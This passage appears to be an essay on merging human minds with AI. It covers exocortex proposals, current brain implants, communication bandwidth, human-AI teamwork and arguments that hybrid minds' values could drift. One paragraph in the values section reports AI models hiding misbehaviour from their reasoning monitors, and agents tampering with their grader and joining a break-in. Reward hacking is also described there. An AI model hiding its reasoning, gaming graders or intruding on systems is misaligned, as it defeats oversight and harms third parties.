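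Pierucci and colleagues similarly argue that if love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem each correspond to a point in a model's internal space, the geometry guarantees only that a midpoint between them exists. Whether that midpoint means anything depends on whether the model behaves consistently when its internal state is there. The same applies to a midpoint between a human mind and an artificial one.

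A hybrid could be strange in a way that neither of its parts is. Even if the person's values were unchanged and the AI system was an ordinary one, a tightly merged mind would be organised unlike any existing mind. Engineers could pause, copy or restart the artificial part while the human part carried on, so someone might lose half of a thought for an afternoon, or have the artificial half of a memory restored from last week's copy.

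## How far merging could change human abilities

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, give an unusually detailed account of how a brain and a machine could become one mind. They aim to show that an exocortex, a prosthetic extension of the brain, is possible in principle, and they acknowledge leaving out most of the engineering. Their argument assumes that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs one general algorithm, that this algorithm produces unified attention, and that the cortex can move information from one area to another.

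### The exocortex

Sotala and Valpola think that the areas of the cortex run variations of a single method. If they're right, engineers wouldn't have to understand hundreds of methods before they could build an artificial area. Their reason is that an area can learn to handle inputs it doesn't normally get. When surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes of young animals to the area that normally deals with sound, that area developed visual representations. Mice normally have two kinds of colour receptor, but mice born with an added gene for a third pigment develop colour vision like a primate's. Adults can also adapt to some extent. People who wear a display that turns images into a tickling pattern on the tongue come to experience the pattern as something like sight.

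Sotala and Valpola's second assumption is that biased competition is the mechanism behind both attention and the unity of conscious thought. Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed this model in 1995. Each area of the cortex has a main input, which often allows several interpretations. For example, a dark shape at the end of a street could be a dog or a rubbish bag. The interpretations compete within the area, and signals from neighbouring areas bias the competition, so if the hearing areas are representing a bark, the dog interpretation wins. It then biases the competition in other areas, and soon much of the cortex is representing the same dog without any central controller.

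An exocortex would therefore become part of the mind if it followed the same rule as the brain's own areas and had enough connections for each side to influence which representation wins in the other. For example, a dog represented in the exocortex could make the brain's own areas settle on a dog, and vice versa. After the device was connected, each area would still have to learn from experience what its neighbours' signals mean, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take at least days, and more likely months or years.

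After that, functions could start to move from the brain to the exocortex. Long-term memories form first in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and the cortex gradually takes over their storage without the person noticing. Sotala and Valpola infer that having an exocortex do part of one's thinking wouldn't feel like anything in particular. As the biological cortex aged and died, the exocortex could take on more of its work. Regions outside the cortex would need replacements too, and without them the person would still depend on a living brain for those regions' functions.

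### One stream of attention or several

By the same reasoning, if two brains had a rich enough direct connection, competition would run across both and a single interpretation would win everywhere. The two people would become one thinker with one focus of attention and both sets of memories. Sotala and Valpola describe this as a split-brain operation in reverse. Cutting the connection later would produce two thinkers again, each with access only to its own knowledge and whatever had crossed over from the other while they were joined.

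They regard this as a poor design because two people would end up with the attention of one, and even one person's attention misses a lot. For example, viewers following the ball in a basketball game may not notice someone in a gorilla suit walking among the players. They argue that a brain can't run two conscious thought processes at once because the patterns of activity would interfere with each other. An exocortex could keep the patterns apart while every process used the same connection strengths, which store memory. Anything one process learned would change those strengths and so become available to the others.

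A good example of the benefit is an economist who coalesces with a physicist. Some phenomenon in economics may resemble one in physics in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both would notice. The two could discover the resemblance by talking, but one of them would first have to suspect that something they knew was worth explaining to the other. If they coalesced, they could notice it directly, because they could draw on knowledge from both fields without first knowing that it was relevant.

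Part of this design already exists in software. Companies that run language models serve many conversations at once from one set of connection strengths, and the conversations don't interfere. But those strengths normally stay fixed during use, so nothing learned in one conversation carries over to another. A person tightly linked to such a system would have one biological stream of attention and many artificial processes, which would be more like managing a large staff than having several consciousnesses.

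### How the neuroscience has held up

Later evidence partly supports the idea of a general cortical algorithm. In *Shared and Distinct Transcriptomic Cell Types across Neocortical Areas*, Tasic and colleagues (2018) compared cells from a visual area and a motor area of the mouse cortex by the genes they used. The inhibitory cell types were mostly the same in both areas, while most of the excitatory types occurred in only one. This fits a common plan with local variations, roughly as Sotala and Valpola claimed, but it doesn't show which variations an artificial cortical area could leave out.

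Sotala and Valpola's view of how far the adult cortex can adapt looks more doubtful. In *Against Cortical Reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) re-examined classic studies in which the brain seemed to have given an area a new function after an injury or the loss of a sense. They concluded that the brain had mostly strengthened abilities it already had. Sotala and Valpola cite a French civil servant whose skull was largely full of fluid as evidence that adults can adapt to slow changes, but his condition began in infancy, when brains are most adaptable. An exocortex for adults would have to join areas that had specialised long ago.

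Biased competition remains a leading model of attention. The link from attention to consciousness is less well established. Sotala and Valpola rely on global workspace theory's claim that a stimulus becomes fully conscious when it triggers activity across the whole cortex. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested that theory and a major rival by having supporters of both commit to predictions in advance, and some of each theory's predictions failed. Sotala and Valpola also treat it as settled that cutting the corpus callosum produces two minds, but later split-brain research makes that much less certain.

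No experiment has shown a mental function moving into a machine. When a memory moves from the hippocampus to the cortex, it moves between tissues that evolved and developed together, and researchers still dispute whether detailed memories ever become independent of the hippocampus. The closest experiment to a transfer into a machine is described in *Developing a Hippocampal Neural Prosthetic to Facilitate Human Memory Encoding and Recall* (Hampson et al., 2018). The researchers recorded from the hippocampus of epilepsy patients during a memory task, identified the firing patterns that accompanied success in each patient, and then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns. Recall improved by roughly a third, but the device only helped the hippocampus function and stored no memories itself.

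Takeover is therefore the weakest part of the proposal. A present-day language model also would not work as the exocortex, because nobody has designed one to exchange signals with living cortex by the rules of biased competition.

### What brain implants can do now

Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and can no longer speak intelligibly or use his hands. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how he talks using 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sounds he is trying to make, and a language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

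Over nearly two years, Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute. When the researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, the latest decoder got over 99% of the words right. Sentences he composed himself were harder to decode. He rated 53% of them as completely correct immediately and corrected a further 13%. In Harrell and Card's *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he writes that he can do "everything a normal computer user does, just slower."

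Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) reports that earlier speech implants reached 78 and 62 words a minute. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* gives 22 words a minute for a system that decodes typing.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has the most users of the newer companies. Its device has 1,024 electrodes, and 21 people were participating in January 2026. The company claims speeds of more than 10 bits a second with a cursor and 40 words a minute, and it is aiming for 140 words a minute, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). By November it had worked with more than 30 people, Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026)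 reports. The FDA has approved a more advanced kind of trial, which will measure whether the implant makes people with ALS more independent in daily life. A separate speech trial began in October 2025 and has room for six people, according to the registry entry in Clinical Trials Finder's *VOICE*.

Its competitor Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the first user of its Connexus implant, a woman who received it in June, could choose her own words and speak them in real time. The implant has more than 400 electrodes and sends its signals wirelessly, as News India Times' *She lost her voice* explains, whereas Harrell has connectors protruding from his head. The company quotes sentences that the device decoded perfectly, which is weaker evidence than Card and colleagues' ratings of every sentence over many months. Surgeons can instead thread electrodes through a blood vessel, which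 avoids opening the skull but captures much less signal. One such device, the Stentrode, has 16 electrodes. Mount Sinai's *INdependence Through Endovascular Neuroprosthetic Technology (INTENT)* describes a trial that began in April 2026 of a device placed this way in people with ALS.

These trials aim to restore abilities that people have lost to illness or injury. Neuralink's first trial excludes healthy volunteers, according to the registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *precise robotically implanted brain computer interface*. So there is hardly any evidence on whether an implant could raise a healthy person's abilities above the normal range.

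All of these devices read from the brain. An exocortex would also have to write to it, and writing is much less advanced. The most successful device of this kind is the cochlear implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve with 16 to 22 electrodes and lets many deaf people understand everyday speech. In *A Brain-Computer Interface That Evokes Tactile Sensations Improves Robotic Arm Control*, Flesher and colleagues (2021) stimulated a paralysed man's cortex to give him a sense of touch from a robotic arm, and he then completed tasks in about half the time. Researchers can also produce spots of light this way, but they can't write a sentence or a fact into a brain and don't know what pattern of stimulation would do it.

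### From a thousand channels to 200 million

The corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million axons, the fibres along which nerve cells send signals. Sotala and Valpola guess that joining two minds would take a similar number of connections, or at least millions. The largest implants in use have about a thousand channels, and getting from there to 200 million takes

log₂ (200,000,000 / 1,000) ≈ 17.6 doublings.

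Stevenson and Kording's *How Advances in Neural Recording Affect Data Analysis* (2011) found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, a 200,000-fold increase (17.6 doublings) would take about 130 years.

Electrode counts in human implants have grown somewhat faster. The device that Sotala and Valpola cite from 2006 had 96 electrodes, and Neuralink put 1,024 into its first patient in 2024. That is 3.4 doublings in 18 years, or one every 5.3 years, although two data points are too few to establish a trend. McGill's *2026 Annual Report* lists Neuralink's plans for more than 3,000 channels by 2026, 10,000 by 2027 and 25,000 by 2028, which would mean a doubling about every ten months from 2024.

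| Assumed rate | Doubling time | Years to 1 million channels | Years to 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons, trend to 2011 | 7.4 years | 74 | 130 |
| Human implants, 2006 to 2024 | 5.3 years | 53 | 93 |
| Neuralink's plans, 2024 to 2028 | 0.87 years | 9 | 15 |

The last row extends Neuralink's hopes far beyond the period they cover, and in November Engadget was still describing the existing N1 implant as the company's latest system. The target number of fibres is just as uncertain, since the patient who kept only the rearmost part of his corpus callosum showed no disconnection. If a tenth of the fibres were enough, reaching the target would take 3.3 fewer doublings, or about 25 fewer years at the slowest rate.

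Channel count is a crude measure. An electrode may pick up several neurons or none. Neuralink's first participant lost usable signals from about 85% of his threads within a month, according to R&D World's *Neuralink brain implant enables ALS patient speak again*, and Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* shows that many electrodes also failed in the next participant. Harrell produces more words a minute with 256 electrodes than Neuralink reports with 1,024, because his system decodes speech and Neuralink's decodes other movements. With the same electrodes, he also went from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 when he stopped trying to voice the words and only mouthed them.

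An axon in the corpus callosum is also a much better connection than an electrode, because it ends on particular cells that have adjusted to its signals since before birth. Electrodes lack that history, so even an implant with 200 million channels would need the long period of learning that Sotala and Valpola describe.

### Ten bits a second

A link that carries more data might be of little use if people can't think fast enough to use the extra capacity. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. Bits here measure how much uncertainty a person's choices remove. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits a second. On the same assumptions,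 Harrell's 56 words a minute come to a little under 5.

*On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* reports that the estimate draws on many other activities, including reading, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. The sensory figure comes from one eye, whose six million colour-sensitive cells can each pass on about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in total. The retina compresses this information, so much of it never reaches the brain, but the gap between input and behaviour is enormous even after compression.

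Small differences in method can change estimates of the speed of human thought. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle puts the ceiling at 50 bits per second across a range of tasks. He founded Paradromics and has an interest in fast implants, but even his figure is a tiny fraction of what the senses take in.

If the brain, rather than the fingers or tongue, limits how fast people can communicate, bypassing the muscles will not make them faster. Meister told Scientific American that a person could communicate with a computer wired to their brain no faster than over a telephone. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported* concludes that telepathy with machines would be a rather useless product, because people take in and give out information at about talking speed whatever the medium. This argument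 is strong when applied to healthy people who want to send deliberate messages to an AI system. An implant would save them some effort and perhaps a fraction of a second.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) dispute the number in their reply, *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second*. They object that Zheng and Meister chose tasks in which a person makes a series of deliberate, separate choices. The calculation leaves out nearly all of the brain's continuous control of posture, balance and dozens of muscles. A tennis player decides where to hit the ball at a modest rate, while the nervous system keeps adjusting the whole body to make the shot.

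*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) helps to explain why the two sides disagree. The 10-bit figure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses, and ignores variations in movement that produce the same letter. Existing estimates also come from people using a natural body and a fixed interface, and much of the complexity of behaviour may lie in the body, in lower-level neural control and in the surroundings. The dispute is therefore partly about what to count. Zheng and Meister have a good estimate of how fast people make deliberate choices in familiar tasks, but it doesn't rule out that other processes in the brain could use a faster link.

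In *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, Paradromics distinguishes the rate of behaviour from the amount of neural data needed to decode it. The distinction is sound, although the company has a commercial interest in making it. Evidence about one intended word is spread over many noisy neurons, so a system may have to record a lot of data to recover a few bits reliably. This justifies more electrodes for patients like Harrell, but it isn't evidence that anyone could speak faster than normal. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics also claims more than 200 bits a second for its implant, but that is the device's score on the company's own benchmark, and no patient has communicated at close to that rate.

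The corpus callosum, which links the brain's two halves, shows most clearly where the 10-bit argument stops applying. Cortical neurons fire a few times a second, and each spike carries about 2 bits, so at three spikes a second its 200 million axons could carry up to 1.2 billion bits a second. The real figure must be much lower, since many axons carry overlapping information. Still, a brain that acts at 10 bits a second has a very high-capacity link between its halves, and people do worse on some tasks without it. Much of the information moving within a mind never becomes a deliberate choice. A tight link to an exocortex would carry that kind of information, so Meister's comparison with a telephone doesn't apply to it.

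A person can still achieve a lot over a slow link. Brad Smith, one of Neuralink's first participants, has an app in which the language model Grok 3 suggests replies for him to choose from. Choosing one of four suggestions takes 2 bits and can produce a whole paragraph. A twenty-word instruction to a capable AI system contains about 100 bits and may set off hours of work. As the AI improves, a person can get more done with the same 10 bits a second, but less of the detail in the result comes from them.

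### How well people and AI systems work together

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, a person working with an AI system did better than a person alone but worse than the better of the two alone. These pairs fell short mainly on tasks that required a decision and did relatively well at creating content such as text. They tended to beat the better member when that was the person, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

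Most of those experiments predate today's language models, but later studies often show the same pattern. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors difficult cases to manage. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so the study found no sign that the doctors had added anything.

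In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, by Bean and colleagues (2026), nearly 1,300 members of the public read descriptions of medical problems and had to say what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone from the same descriptions, the language models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted those models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Users left out important details, and when a model suggested the right condition, they often didn't use it.

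Humans and AI can also do better together than either does alone. Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes*, combined diagnoses from doctors and five language models on more than 2,000 cases. The mixed groups beat both the doctors and the models because doctors and models made different mistakes, and one often had the right answer when the other missed it. However, a fixed statistical rule combined the answers, so no doctor had to decide when to believe a model.

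All three studies concern medicine, and none used a model as strong as those of late 2026. Stronger models would improve a pair's absolute performance, but they would also increase the number of tasks at which the AI alone is better than the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs tend to do worse than the AI alone on such tasks.

A tighter coupling would fix only some of this. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study left out details, and an AI system with direct access to what they knew might not need to be told. But when the person and the AI disagreed, someone or something would still have to decide whose answer to act on. In an exocortex, biased competition would select the answer with more support, even if it was wrong, before the person was aware of a disagreement.

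### Which abilities need a link inside the brain

An AI system outside the body can already supply much of what people hope to gain from merging, without surgery. It can look things up, calculate, translate, write programs and work on several tasks at once while its user does something else. Today's implants would add almost nothing for a healthy person. But for someone who can't speak or move, a few hundred electrodes make a very large difference, because they restore access to what other people reach with their hands and voices.

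The economist and the physicist are a harder case because a tool that answers questions doesn't help with a connection nobody thought to ask about. But a language model trained on both subjects can read the economist's draft and point out the connection unprompted. It will miss whatever the economist hasn't written down, including half-formed hunches, which a deep link might pick up. The advantage of coalescence is smaller than it was in 2012, when machines had little usable knowledge of physics or economics.

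A deep link's speed is an advantage in a few tasks. Glancing at a screen and pressing a button takes a few hundred milliseconds, which hardly matters for a question about tax law. The delay would matter to someone who, like the Tetris player with the implant, wanted to use the machine for each of the many small steps in imagining an object or following a melody.

Other abilities seem to require a deep link because they involve having something in one's own mind, rather than knowing about it. They include remembering a fact as one's own without looking it up, sharing another person's sensations, and running two conscious trains of thought. New senses are a partial exception, since the tongue display produces a coarse one without surgery. The only human evidence for the rest is indirect and comes from people such as the Hogan twins, whose brain link formed before birth.

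Suppose one chess player has a strong engine on the table and another has it in an exocortex. Both could play the engine's moves and might get identical results. The first would see a move on a screen and trust it, while the second would find that the move looked right, as good moves do to a grandmaster, and might be unable to tell which part of their mind had found it.

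## Why merged minds might come to have different values

A chess player with an engine in an exocortex can check a strange move by seeing who wins, but there is no similar test for a desire. If a merged mind came to want something new, the desire would probably feel like any other, and the person might never ask where it came from.

Five arguments suggest that merged minds would come to want different things. They concern the brain, the machine, the choices that greater ability brings, loyalty to other people, and competition between hybrids. Each could be right even if the others are wrong. The evidence comes from ordinary brains, separate AI systems, and evolution, so applying it to merged minds requires extrapolation.

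### A balance that evolved for an unaided brain

What a person wants depends on many parts of the brain, whose signals compete and combine. Those parts evolved together, so each works well as long as the others behave normally. Natural selection tested this arrangement only in the conditions our ancestors lived in. An exocortex could change the relative strength of these signals far beyond the normal variation among healthy people. This would probably change what the person wants, even if the machine had no aims of its own.

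Williams syndrome may show how a change in the balance between brain regions can alter what people care about. People with the syndrome lack a short stretch of chromosome 7. They are often extremely sociable, and as children many show little wariness of strangers. They tend to speak fluently but struggle with tasks involving shapes and space. In *The Symbolic Species* (1997), the anthropologist Terrence Deacon explains part of this pattern by the proportions of the brain. The back of the cortex is unusually small while the frontal lobes are spared, so frontal signals, including some social ones, have more influence than they otherwise would. If he is right, people can care more about company and fear strangers less without any addition to the brain.

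But the missing stretch contains more than twenty genes, any of which might affect behaviour in some other way. Part of the verbal skill may also come from practice, because people do more of what they find easy, though practice wouldn't explain the lack of fear.

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, gave a related reason to expect side effects. His law is that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He named it after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose increased intelligence doesn't last. If a simple mutation could make people much more intelligent without drawbacks, it would probably have spread already. Yudkowsky expected other abilities to get worse, because a part of the mind that grows takes neurons from neighbouring parts and makes the rest of the mind rely more on its methods.

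He also guessed that particular emotions evolved to activate particular abilities. Frustration, for example, might trigger the search for a better design. He proposed strengthening an ability by stimulating the matching emotion continuously, preferably from childhood. This method would enhance the ability by changing the person's emotional life, which may also change as a side effect.

The law has exceptions, as Yudkowsky himself stated, and an exocortex seems to be one. A change can be bad for spreading genes but fine for the person. Engineers can also combine several changes that would each do harm alone, a combination that would take ages to evolve. Evolution also couldn't have produced silicon hardware, so the absence of exocortices in nature is no evidence that they would do harm. The argument from balance is stronger because it assumes only that the brain is unprepared for the change.

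A brain could adjust to a merger so well that the person performed every task perfectly and yet cared less about their friends. People recover abilities after strokes and learn to hear with cochlear implants, so brains can adapt to a great deal. But doctors mostly judge recovery by what patients can do, which makes these cases weak evidence that a merged person's values would stay the same. Merging slowly would give the brain time to adjust and make a breakdown less likely, but it would also make a change in values harder to notice.

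The argument doesn't predict which way values would change. Disturbing a delicate system is more likely to cause illness or confusion than a coherent new set of aims, so the argument alone is a better reason to expect damaged minds than alien ones.

### Objectives that come with the machine

Training leaves an AI system tending to rate some results above others, in ways that won't exactly match what any particular person cares about. If an exocortex competed with the brain's own areas, the machine's ratings would influence a choice before the person was aware of it. If a mind's values are what its choices and considered judgments show, the hybrid's values would be partly the machine's.

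There is good evidence that training can produce a mismatch. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) describes reward hacking, in which an AI system scores highly without doing what its designers wanted. He compares this to teachers who drill pupils for an exam at the expense of understanding. Social scientists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target.

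Penalising AI models for misbehaviour doesn't always stop it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. The paper also cites a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

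Heylighen nevertheless denies that language models have goals of their own. Living things have to keep themselves going or die, and he thinks values come from this need. A language model produces text for people and gets its goals from their requests. It also absorbs human values from the text it learns from. On this view, the machine half of a hybrid would serve the person's goals much as a hand does.

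Heylighen may be right that language models have no drive to survive, but they can have values without one, because he defines values as systematic preferences, meaning criteria for rating some options above others. A model absorbs a blend of many writers' values from text, and the company that trains it adjusts them further, so the result could differ a good deal from one person's values. Joining the model to a living body would also weaken Heylighen's reassurance, because the hybrid would have the drive to survive that the model lacks.

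A made-up example shows how much a moderate mismatch might matter. Suppose a hybrid has to choose one of several options. Each option has a score H, for how good it is by the person's own values, and a score M from the machine. Both scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.5, so the person and the machine tend to agree but often differ. The hybrid picks the option with the highest average score, A = (H + M) / 2.

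The correlation between H and A is

√((1 + 0.5) / 2) ≈ 0.87.

For scores like these, the hybrid's choice also gets that share of the best available human score on average. With 10 options, the best option by the person's own ranking scores 1.54 on average, while the hybrid's choice scores 1.33, a shortfall of about 0.21 standard deviations. With 1,000 options, the shortfall is 0.43. The table gives the average human score of the chosen option under different assumptions.

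| Options | Person's ranking | Equal weights | Three-quarters weight on machine | Machine's ranking | Equal weights, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.77 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.81 | 2.25 | 1.62 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.21 | 3.37 | 2.43 | 0.1 |

The shortfall grows as the machine gets more weight. But a person may still be better off, by their own standards, merging with a machine whose values differ somewhat from theirs if it lets them compare more options. Someone working alone might manage to compare only 10 options and end up with a choice worth 1.54 to them. If the machine lets the pair compare 1,000, the equal-weight choice is worth 2.81 to that person, and even the option the machine ranks highest is worth 1.62.

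This result depends on the scores following a bell curve, in which extreme scores are very rare. The machine's score can be written as M = 0.5H + E, where E is the part unrelated to the person's values. The last column keeps the correlation and overall spread the same but gives E heavier tails, so extreme values are much more common. (The figures are approximate and use Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.) This makes little difference with 10 options, but with a million, the winner is usually an option with an extremely high E, which the person would find hardly better than one picked at random. If the extreme values were in the person's own scores instead, the hybrid would do well, because a few options would be so good that one of them would nearly always have the highest average.

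Nobody knows which of these cases would be closest to a real hybrid. Reward hacking is a reason to take the heavy-tailed errors seriously, because it means finding options that score very well for the wrong reason. In a tightly merged mind, the person might also have no separate access to H, and the average might be how much they felt they liked each option.

### Choices for which nobody's values were tested

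The shortfall in the example assumes that the person's own scores remain a good guide however many options there are, which may not be true. People form their values in a limited range of situations, where experience and other people correct them. A much more capable mind would have options far outside that range, and its values might give no clear answer there, or a bad one. This could happen even if the machine were perfectly obedient.

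In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), the AI safety writer Wei Dai compared people to machine-learning systems, which often do well on cases like those they were trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. An AI system that tried to help people might give them power faster than their moral thinking could develop. It might also offer them things that some part of their motivation couldn't resist, much as games and social media do now but more strongly.

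King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, forgetting that he also wanted to eat and to hug the people he loved. Heylighen uses this story to explain why nobody can write down a full list of human values for a machine, since people rely on many values they aren't aware of. But Midas was a human choosing for himself, and people often discover what they care about only after losing it. The more power they have, the more they can lose before they find out.

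Sotala, who proposed the exocortex with Valpola, describes a slower route to different values in *Technology will destroy human nature*, in which people can edit their own desires. Hardly anyone now wants to be permanently blissful and do nothing, but someone having a bad day might choose to feel slightly better all the time, which makes the next small change more attractive. The person agrees to each change but ends up with desires they would have refused at the start.

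Joe Carlsmith's *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) applies a worry about AI to people. Yudkowsky and others fear that a powerful AI with almost the right values could still produce a worthless world, because pursuing a slightly wrong goal to the extreme leads far from the right one. Carlsmith points out that people's values also differ slightly from each other's. If small differences matter that much, giving vast power to any one person should look dangerous too. He presents this more as a challenge to that reasoning than as an established result.

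The strongest reason to doubt this argument is that a capable mind might also be better at working out what it values. People have extended their values to cover choices their ancestors never faced, such as whether to use contraception or donate a kidney. A hybrid could do this better, with more knowledge and a clearer view of the consequences. It could also wait to use an ability until it had thought the matter through.

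That would help if wisdom grew along with power, but an exocortex might make someone a brilliant engineer long before it improved their moral judgment. Two people can also reason carefully from slightly different starting points and end up further apart, and no experiment can show which of them extended their values correctly. People debated contraception and organ donation publicly for decades, but a hybrid that thinks much faster than its neighbours would have to settle many questions alone.

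Heylighen raises a different objection, that no physical computer could work out the value of every possible outcome because there are too many combinations. If so, no mind will ever pursue any goal to its true extreme, which counts against the most dramatic versions of the argument. But to go wrong, a hybrid would only need to reach options that humans had never learned to judge.

### When other people no longer seem alike

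A hybrid could also keep a recognisable morality but stop applying it to ordinary people. Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics professor, warned of this in *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003), which draws on experiments on his own body and raises the possibility that cyborgs might act against humanity's interests.

Warwick (2016), in *Transhumanism*, describes his experiments on himself. In 1998, a doctor put a radio identification chip in his arm that let him open doors and switch on lights. Surgeons later placed a hundred-electrode array in a nerve in his arm. He used it to sense distances by ultrasound, control a robotic hand over the internet, and exchange simple signals with his wife's nervous system. He thinks a link to the brain would go much further. Part of the system that makes a person's moral decisions would then no longer be human, and a network connection might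 compromise the person's autonomy. He asks whether such people would regard ordinary humans roughly as humans now regard cows or chimpanzees.

The philosopher Anne Gerdes comes closest to supplying a step that Warwick leaves out. In *The Relation Between Human Ethics and Cyborg Ethics*, she suggests that people share an understanding of what is good partly because they have similar bodies and similar vulnerability. They know what it means to be tired, to fall ill and to need help. A hybrid that could restore its memories from a copy and talk to other hybrids without speech would have less of this in common with the humans around it. If concern for others depends on seeing them as similar to oneself, that concern would weaken.

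Warwick's own experiments don't test this, because the results he lists are all about sensing, control and communication, and the electrodes were in his arm. Everyday experience also gives reason to doubt it, since people care about creatures very unlike themselves. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, point to the huge audience for videos of animals befriending each other. The first hybrids would also have human parents and old friends, and would remember being human.

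But affection for animals is an uncomfortable comparison. Sarma and Hay also imagine a household robot that cooks the family cat because it recognizes the cat's nutritional value but not its place in the family. They remark that it is far from obvious which animals people love and which they eat, and that people on a farm may love and eat the same animal. A hybrid might similarly be devoted to its unmerged family and indifferent to strangers. Affection also doesn't rule out control, since even kind owners decide where their pets live and whether they breed.

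The argument that hybrids would sympathize mainly with each other is weakest for the first hybrids, whose friends and colleagues would mostly be unmerged. It is stronger if hybrids spend most of their time together, and stronger still for anyone who merges as a child and barely remembers life before it. This narrowing of sympathy would also be a smaller change in values than the other arguments predict. Humans have often reserved their sympathy for their own group, so a hybrid that did the same would be dangerous but not especially alien.

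### Competition among hybrids

The values of a hybrid population could change even if every individual kept the values it started with. Suppose hybrids differ in how much time and energy they give to friendship, play and other things people value for their own sake. Suppose also those who give less to these things earn more, gain more influence and have their designs copied more often. If nobody steps in, most hybrids will eventually be the kind that gives these things the least time and energy.

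Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) explores this possibility to weaken the belief that evolution, left to itself, will lead somewhere good, though he doesn't claim that it will happen. In a passage that Sotala quotes, Bostrom points out that humour, love, art and sport helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, and asks why we should expect them to keep doing so. He suggests that the most successful workers of the future might do nothing except repetitive drudgery.

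Another of Bostrom's scenarios comes especially close to describing hybrid minds. People first pay outside programs to do their arithmetic, then to put their thoughts into words, and finally to make their personal decisions. Each step saves effort. In Sotala's account, they remove more and more of their brains until no conscious experience is left.

Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* illustrates the mechanism with an experiment from 1967. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, then kept moving some of the copies to fresh dishes. The RNA no longer needed to carry instructions for a protein coat, as it did in nature, and shorter strands could copy themselves faster. After 74 generations, it had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220.

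The RNA was supplied with everything it needed, so it is a poor model for people who live among other people. A hybrid that couldn't make friends or enjoy an idea for its own sake might be a bad colleague and a bad scientist. One commenter on Sotala's essay objected that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction. But competition would preserve these traits only while they gave an advantage, and a convincing imitation of friendliness might be just as useful.

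Selection on hybrids could also be fast, because a company can copy a successful machine half in minutes, while a human brain takes about twenty years to mature. Firms could promote the most productive pairs, and other people could then install the same software. The machine halves would change quickly while the human halves stayed much the same, which would shift the balance between them.

Ideas would be under selection too. Solé and colleagues model how an idea spreads through a mixed population of people and language models. Leaving out the terms for ideas that change into other ideas, their equation is

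dx/dt = x (f − f̄),

where x is how common the idea is, f is how readily it spreads, and f̄ is the average for all ideas. An idea becomes more common if it spreads better than average, whether or not it is good for the people who hold it. That was always true, but ideas used to need human minds or institutions to survive. Now language models can copy and recombine them cheaply, and in the model they also forget more slowly than people do.

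Solé and colleagues suggest that human-AI pairs might eventually become units of selection, "shaped by pressures increasingly opaque to human values". They add that this might not produce stable joint individuals. When separate organisms merged into larger ones in the past, as cells did in the first animals, something had to limit conflict between the parts. Without a similar mechanism, the human in a hybrid might become too dependent on the AI.

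Competition may also favour helpfulness. Lo and Zhao model AI systems that compete for resources and depend on people for repairs. A system that helps people uses up resources it could have used to copy itself. If everyone benefits equally, including people who support its rivals, helping is a disadvantage. But copies of the same system share their connection strengths and infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. If people restore the helpful systems first, helping works like insurance. Growth compounds, so a type that grows a little more slowly but survives disasters can outgrow one that doesn't.

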